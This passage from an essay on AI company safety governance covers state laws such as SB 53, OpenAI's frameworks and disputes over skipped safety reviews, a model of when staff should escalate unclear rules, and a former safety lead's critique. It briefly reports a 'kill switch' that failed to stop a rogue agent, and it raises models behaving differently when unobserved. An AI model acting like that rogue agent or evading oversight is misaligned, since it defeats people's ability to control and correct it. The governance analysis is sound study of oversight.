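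SB 53 is more specific about reporting. Large developers must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous internal channel to use if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any who are accused in the report. Under its reporting policy, Anthropic gives directors a similar quarterly update.

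The monthly update is a small but valuable rule, and NASA's damage team could have benefited from something like it in 2003. But a month is a long time in a dispute about a release, and the company only has to report the status, so it could give the same report each time.

California's SB 53 requires companies to report incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury to the authorities within 24 hours, and other incidents within 15 days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to go further by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, although they might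 also be necessary. The monitoring would produce more warnings, and someone would still need the authority to act on them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets the same revenue threshold as SB 53. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. An Illinois law taking effect the same day goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California followed with its own audit law in September 2026.

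### What the companies publish

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside the Preparedness Framework. It is OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 and also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. It covers some risks that the Preparedness Framework does not track, such as harmful manipulation. It also sets a much lower threshold of harm than the Preparedness Framework does, applying to single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

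Section 6 makes OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company in the OpenAI group, responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the EU code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". The section does not identify any individual, even by job title. It describes the two companies' internal governance only as structures "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws".

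Naming a legal entity lets a regulator know which company to fine, but it does not help an engineer who needs an answer soon. The public document also covers only oversight, one of the code's four responsibilities. The fuller version that OpenAI keeps for the EU may assign the other three to particular executives, but the code does not require the company to publish their names.

Choosing the Irish board creates another difficulty, because the people who build and release OpenAI's models mostly work for a different company on another continent. British regulators already deal with this problem in banking, where an executive at a foreign parent who has significant influence over a British bank may also need the PRA's approval, wherever that person works. Under a similar rule for AI, some executives at the American parent would be answerable to a European regulator, along with the Irish directors,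 for decisions made in San Francisco.

Other parts of the document are equally unclear about who decides. A model "may be approved" for further development if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the approver is not named. For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The new framework's section on changes, titled "Update and approval process", also has no named approver. Several officers, including the heads of preparedness and information security, may propose changes to the framework. The legal department determines which changes are required, and two boards see the material ones "for oversight".

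The second framework may also have changed what California can enforce. The clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is in the Preparedness Framework but not in the new document, where OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety measures instead. If only the new document counts under SB 53, a developer in the same position could ignore the old clause without breaking the duty to follow its framework. But the older framework could also count, because OpenAI describes its practices in the two frameworks "together" and relies on an appendix to the older one. It is therefore unclear whether the Preparedness Framework is legally binding.

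Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the job of interpreting the company's main safety policy, which is more than its main competitors' published frameworks offered in 2025. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, plans for dealing with a dangerous model went to internal councils for approval. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a leadership team decided on releases. xAI wrote in a draft that month that it intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each main area of danger. These owners would come closest to the British model, provided xAI appointed them and told its staff who they were.

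### Who settles an unclear clause

The EU code separates the executives who own a risk from those who monitor it, so the two will sometimes read a safety rule differently. Suppose the head of research thinks an overnight scan counts as "monitoring" and the chief risk officer disagrees. The code doesn't rank them. The head of research would probably decide, because he or she manages the risk, and the chief risk officer could complain to the board. The code would also allow a company to give the chief risk officer the power to make a binding ruling. If the matter reached the Commission, the Commission could impose its own reading of the AI Act, subject to the European courts, but most likely after the release.

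SB 53 also leaves interpretation to the company at first. The attorney general can dispute the company's reading in court, where a judge would settle it. The law gives the company no procedure for asking the state beforehand, whereas a nuclear operator can do so by applying for a licence amendment. An employee who thinks the company has misread its framework can report a violation through the anonymous channel, and the directors should hear of it within three months. This is the closest the law comes to an escalation route, but the employee has to allege wrongdoing to use it, and the company must investigate the allegation but need not rule on what the disputed clause means.

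The British regime doesn't assign anyone to interpret unclear rules either. Its advantage is that the person responsible for an area must answer for how the rules are interpreted there. If Abarca had ruled that "ready" included tests due the following week, he would have been responsible for that ruling and had to defend it as a reasonable step. The regulators also publish worked examples on matters such as when two executives may share a post, which settle some questions before a bank has to ask.

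Auditors will soon have to interpret such clauses, because they cannot check whether an AI company has followed its framework without deciding what the framework requires. If an auditor accepts the company's reading, the audit will show only that the company was consistent. Under a stricter reading, the auditor may find a breach where the company saw none, and the company will have to defend its interpretation to an outsider. In either case, a written ruling from before the release, with reasons and a name on it, would give the auditor something to check.

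## How much to send upward, and to whom: models and proposals

An AI company that wants written rulings to show its auditors could order staff to refer every doubt about a safety rule to a senior official. The official would soon have a long backlog, much of it trivial. If staff referred only the doubts that worried them, some dangerous misreadings would be missed, because people who misread a rule often feel sure of their reading. Simple arithmetic helps a company choose between these extremes, and economists have studied how organisations divide decisions between levels. Two episodes at OpenAI show that it also matters who decides whether to refer a question.

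### When an employee should ask

An employee who is unsure what a rule means should ask for a ruling if $pL > C$, where $p$ is the chance of misreading the rule, $L$ is the loss from misreading it, and $C$ is the loss from waiting for the ruling.

The engineer in the earlier example has to release a model on Friday and does not know whether "monitoring" means a live filter or an overnight scan. Suppose the engineer is 90 per cent sure that the scan is enough. If that is wrong, the company will release a dangerous model with too weak a safeguard, at an average loss of $5 million. (Most such releases would do no harm, but one in 1,000 might lead to a disaster costing $5 billion.) Going ahead without asking therefore has an expected cost of $500,000 (0.1 × $5 million), while holding the release for half a week to ask costs $200,000, so the engineer should ask. Only an engineer who was at least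 96 per cent sure could justify not asking, because $200,000 is 4 per cent of $5 million.

This calculation assumes the ruling would be correct. If the head of safeguards would catch only half of the engineer's misreadings, asking is worth $250,000, which is still slightly more than the delay costs. It also leaves out later releases. If four more teams would misread the phrase the same way, one recorded answer protects five releases, and the question is worth asking even if the engineer is 99 per cent sure (5 × 0.01 × $5 million = $250,000).

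The least reliable number is the chance of a misreading, because the engineer supplies it. An engineer who would rather not ask can go from 90 to 98 per cent sure without learning anything new, and the calculation then favours staying silent. Delay and misuse also harm different people. An engineer who delays a launch will face complaints from colleagues that week. If a stranger misuses the model a year later, probably nobody will trace the harm to the engineer's reading of one word. Employees who consider only the consequences for themselves will therefore ask too rarely, unless the company punishes mistakes so harshly that they ask about everything.

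A company can do the calculation in advance for whole classes of question, so that it doesn't rely on each employee's estimate. The eight criteria in the American nuclear rule concern the effects of a change on the plant, so an engineer's confidence is irrelevant. An AI company could decide that employees must escalate any doubt about a safeguard for a dangerous capability, but that a team can settle doubts about the layout of a system card itself.

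### How long the answer takes

The cost of delay depends on how many other people are asking. Suppose the head of safeguards can answer 10 questions a week on average. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from question to answer is

$$T = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}$$

| Questions arriving each week | Average time to an answer | Average number of open questions |
|---|---|---|
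| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

An answer takes half a week when 8 questions arrive each week, and two weeks when 9.5 do, even though the head of safeguards still has enough time on average to answer them all. Questions arrive unevenly, and an idle hour on Monday can't be used to answer six questions that arrive on Thursday. Backlogs take longer to clear when there is less spare time.

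The formula assumes that questions arrive at random, independently and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that answer times vary at random, with many short answers and a few long ones. One person deals with the questions in order, nobody gives up waiting, and the system has run long enough for the averages to settle. If arrivals reach capacity, the backlog grows without limit. If every answer took the same time, the averages for 8 and 9.5 questions would fall to 0.3 and 1.05 weeks. In practice, questions bunch together before a launch, which makes waits longer, and a committee that meets once a month adds further delay.

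For the engineer, a delay of half a week cost $200,000. At the same rate, two weeks would cost $800,000, more than the $500,000 expected loss from going ahead. So an extra one and a half questions a week from colleagues is enough to make asking no longer worthwhile. Employees who learn how long answers take may stop asking. The queue then gets shorter, and the head of safeguards may wrongly conclude that the rules have become clearer.

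A small improvement can also shorten the wait a great deal. If staff can find the answers to 1.5 of the 9.5 weekly questions in a searchable record of past rulings instead of asking, the average wait falls from two weeks to half a week. Hiring enough help to answer 11.5 questions a week would have the same effect. The head of safeguards can also give priority to questions that are holding up a release, but the others will then wait longer.

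### Garicano's knowledge hierarchies

Someone still has to decide which questions employees should learn to answer themselves. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) models an organisation whose members meet problems and can learn, at a cost, to solve them. Teaching everybody everything would be wasteful, because most people would seldom use what they had learned about rare problems. Front-line workers therefore learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a smaller group of specialists, who pass any they cannot solve to a still smaller group above them.

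The scarce resource is the specialists' time, which they spend on every question they hear, including those they cannot answer. Suppose each worker meets one problem a week and can solve a share $F$ of them, and a specialist needs $h$ weeks to deal with each of the others. One specialist can then support

$$\frac{1}{h(1-F)}$$

workers. If a question takes half a day ($h = 0.1$ of a working week) and workers solve 80 per cent of their problems, one specialist can support 50 workers. If training raises the share to 90 per cent, the specialist can support 100.

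These figures leave out waiting time. Fifty workers who each pass on a fifth of their problems send up 10 questions a week, which is all the specialist can answer, so the backlog would grow without limit. To keep the average wait at half a week, the company could assign only 40 workers to each specialist.

Garicano also showed that workers learn less and send more problems upward when asking becomes easier, and solve more problems themselves when learning becomes easier. A chat channel to the head of safeguards will therefore probably lengthen the queue, while a good record of rulings shortens it by making learning easier.

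Garicano's model fits unclear safety rules less well than it fits a factory or a law firm. Its workers know when they have failed to solve a problem, and they pass it on because they gain nothing by keeping it. An engineer who picks the wrong reading of a safeguard may never discover the mistake if the release goes smoothly, and may also prefer the reading that allows the release. An escalation route for unclear safety rules therefore needs a compulsory trigger.

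Frequency is also a poor guide to danger. In the model, workers handle common problems, but a question about who may see an AI model's weights could come up every week and should still go to a senior person each time, at least until someone records a general ruling. Workers can settle a rare question about the wording of a press release themselves. A company should sort questions by the loss a mistake could cause as well as by how often they arise.

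### Formal and real authority

A recommendation can in effect settle a question even if the person who receives it is free to reject it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which project is best. If the superior finds out, they decide. If only the subordinate finds out, the superior does best to accept the subordinate's recommendation, provided their interests are similar enough, because choosing blindly could be disastrous.

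Suppose a chief executive has time to master the details of one launch in five, while the company's advisers master nine in ten. In $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72$ per cent of launches, the advisers will know the answer and the chief executive will not, so the chief executive will confirm what they propose. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could therefore settle most questions in practice, even though its recommendations are not binding.

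Aghion and Tirole showed that subordinates have more real authority when their superior is overloaded or a decision is urgent. A superior who studies every case keeps more control, but subordinates then put less work into recommendations they expect the superior to replace. This is an argument for letting a safety group's advice stand in ordinary cases.

The advisers' real authority is weakest when they are most likely to object. A chief executive will find time to form a view on a launch that matters to revenue. The condition about similar interests may also fail, because the chief executive is accountable for the delay and the advisers for the danger. Only formal authority protects the advisers' judgement in such a case, and only if someone sends them the question.

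### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India through its search engine, Bing, without the safety board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test. OpenAI's leadership reportedly did not hear of the test at the time. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it.

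These reports are compatible if the advice came from staff below the leadership. In that case, some people at OpenAI had told Microsoft not to run the test, but nobody made sure that the company's leaders knew Microsoft had gone ahead. With a duty to tell OpenAI's directors about any deployment without clearance, McCauley would not have had to depend on a chance conversation.

The episode came up again in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in California. Musk, who helped found and fund the company, accused it of betraying its charitable purpose. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports the testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, who confirmed that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it. Campbell did not think that model posed a huge risk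 but wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, which may have helped OpenAI in court but does not affect her account of the missed review.

Campbell's point about precedent fits the earlier calculation. Reviewing one low-risk model may not be worthwhile. But if a company skips the review whenever a model seems safe, the people who want the release will make that judgment, even when a model is dangerous.

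The other episode concerned a model that *The New Yorker* identified as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the episode, testified in a video deposition shown on 6 May 2026 that Altman had told her the legal department had determined that the model did not need to go through the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

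Altman testified a week later. Musk's lawyer asked him about former OpenAI directors' accusations that he was dishonest, and he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The suit was about OpenAI's change from a non-profit mission to a profit-making structure, so the verdict does not establish whose account of the model was right.

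Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman and Kwon gave her different accounts, because she heard both and spoke under oath. Some caution is reasonable because she now runs a competing AI company. Her testimony is weaker evidence of why the accounts differed. Altman may have known his was false, as she believed, or he may have misunderstood the lawyers. When a lawyer says that no law requires a review, a listener can easily think that the company's own rules do not require one either.

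Whichever explanation is right, OpenAI's process was too weak. Whether the board would review a new model depended, at least for a while, on one executive's spoken report of what the lawyers had concluded. Murati discovered the discrepancy only because she checked. If the company had required a written decision from whoever had the power to exempt a model, she could have asked to see it.

The board itself would have been the best body to decide whether it needed to review a model. It would sometimes have reviewed models unnecessarily, but that takes only a few days of work, whereas nobody may notice when a model that needs review is left out. OpenAI has since moved in this direction by letting its Safety Advisory Group make the final decision on which models the Preparedness Framework covers. The Indian test shows that this power is not enough, because Microsoft could put the model into Bing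 without the board's clearance. The board also needed someone who controlled the deployment and would refuse to proceed until it had answered.

### Three lines of defence and later proposals

Proposals for AI companies have mostly borrowed from older industries. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) adapted a model common in banking. Research and product teams form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in risk management and compliance form the second line, advising the teams and challenging their judgement. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board of directors whether the first two are doing their jobs. Schuett argued that this division could expose risks nobody was covering and help directors supervise executives.

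Banks have had mixed results with the three-lines model. The parliamentary commission behind Britain's Senior Managers Regime concluded that it had given banks a misplaced sense of security, that responsibilities had become blurred, and that risk and audit staff had lacked the standing to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. An AI company that copied the structure could have the same problem, since its most valued employees are the researchers who build the AI models.

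The three lines model, like the EU code, does not specify whose reading of an unclear rule prevails, so a company that adopts it still has to give someone the power to issue binding rulings.

Internal auditors could find the questions that nobody asked, which neither of the other lines is well placed to do. They could take a sample of past releases, look for safeguards with two plausible readings and check whether anyone had sought a ruling. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett proposed a team that would continually assess a company's risk management, report directly to the board and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett also acknowledged that internal audit slows work down and costs money, that there is little empirical evidence for its benefits, and that it depends on auditors who are able and willing to find fault.

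*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company must make about a new review body's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, way of making decisions and resources. It compares the options for each without recommending a single design. The queue example is a reason to take resources more seriously than companies often do. A board with binding powers that can hear only 10 questions a week will either delay the whole company or push staff into finding ways around it.

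Later work has focused on specific weaknesses in AI companies' rules. Campos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, proposed pairing measurable indicators of risk with measurable indicators of how well the protections work. If a risk indicator passes a set level, the matching protection indicator has to reach a set level too. Staff would then have fewer vague clauses to ask about, but someone would have to choose the indicators, and a new kind of model might make them misleading.

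*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) covers models that a company uses internally, whether or not it later releases them. It proposes a technical team to supervise this use and an oversight board above that team. OpenAI's two disputes in 2026 suggest that the focus on internal use was sensible, since both concerned models that the company was using or testing internally.

### What an AI agent should do with unclear instructions

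An AI agent that works for hours without supervision will also meet instructions that are vague or contradictory. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, acknowledges that stopping to wait for a human can waste a lot of time on a long task. The agent should therefore look for ways to lose less time, such as asking a question and doing other work while it waits, or making a choice that people can easily see and reverse. It should be much more willing to stop and ask for confirmation before a destructive action.

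This is close to the condition $pL > C$. Doing other work while waiting reduces $C$, and choosing a reversible option reduces $L$. A coding agent unsure which of two files its user wants to replace could write a new file beside them, explain what it has done and carry on. If it is unsure whether it may delete a customer database, it should wait for an answer, even if it is fairly confident what the answer will be.

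The constitution also sets an interim default: when the business deploying Claude gives it two conflicting instructions, one more permissive and one more cautious, Claude should generally follow the more cautious one. Where the constitution itself is unclear, Claude should adopt the reading that makes the document most coherent, given its text and Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. This attention to purpose is consistent with Fuller's views, but it leaves the model to interpret its own rules. He and colleagues found that language models often gave conflicting interpretations of what Anthropic's earlier principles required.

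Under another passage, if an AI agent without the authority to approve an action relays an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that someone gave approval. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially if the action is harmful or irreversible, and be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. Murati did much the same when she went to Kwon. This would be a good rule for human employees too, including when the chief executive relays the approval.

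Anthropic's guidance covers when an agent should ask, but somebody at the business using the agent still has to answer. If 1,000 agents each finish one task a day and have a question on one task in 100, they will ask 50 questions in a five-day week, five times as many as the head of safeguards in the earlier example could answer. The business would have to add reviewers, write clearer instructions, or restrict its agents to work where their mistakes are easy to undo.

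### Robinson's criticism and the replies

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he argued that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards as problems emerge, which it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

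Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson's examples included the Hugging Face break-in and a "kill switch" that more recently failed to stop a rogue agent. He called for AI companies to use safety expertise from other fields, and for new science to ensure that more capable models behave well when nobody is watching. As far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

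Thezvi went further and argued that without a strong safety culture "there is no hope", because people determined to game a rule will always find a way. OpenAI's handling of its halt clause gives this some support. So does the Starliner flight, where a written right to formal dissent did not ensure that NASA's managers listened well.

But the argument is too strong if it means that rules matter little until the culture is right. The industries Robinson admires have some of the most detailed safety rules in the world, and their cultures developed alongside those rules. An engineer at a nuclear plant can insist on an evaluation without seeming disloyal because a federal regulation requires it, whereas an engineer at a company without such a rule needs personal courage to insist. Requiring employees to ask in certain situations can make asking normal, and employees who see colleagues get prompt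 answers are more likely to ask too.

Robinson does not reject regulation either. In a National Public Radio interview, transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he compared AI companies with airports, where other safeguards prevent a disaster if a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box. He said that government could make such redundancy "an expectation". Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* interprets his basic argument in a later interview with the journalist Ezra Klein as being that regulation is necessary.

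OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. These measures are relevant, and OpenAI did pause some training in August, but they do not address the complaint that the company lacks people with experience of running dangerous systems safely.

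Some of the replies thezvi collected came from OpenAI staff. Joshua Achiam called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and thought that practices adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. An employee who posts as roon defended iterative deployment as "a massive success" and argued that if further scaling has become too dangerous, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, regretted helping to spread the term "iterative deployment". He still thinks companies should learn from real use, but objects to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping but not learning.

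Roon and Brundage disagree more about which mistakes a company can still risk than about the past. Trial and error is reasonable when errors are small and reversible, as many were with early chatbots, but it is much harder to defend when a single error could let a model break into other companies' systems. In the escalation calculation, $L$ is now so large that even a small chance of misreading a rule can justify a long delay.

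Thezvi made the opposite complaint, that Robinson's remedy does not go far enough. On this view, methods from aviation and nuclear power may prevent ordinary accidents but will not control an AI system more capable than its supervisors. Robinson partly agrees, since he regards alignment as an unsolved scientific problem. A better escalation route cannot solve that problem, because nobody at the top of the company knows the answer either, but it can bring the question to someone with the authority to pause the work until more is known.

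According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a change in OpenAI's thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. He objected to the pace of the whole company, and the framework he helped write does not require anyone to rule on that.
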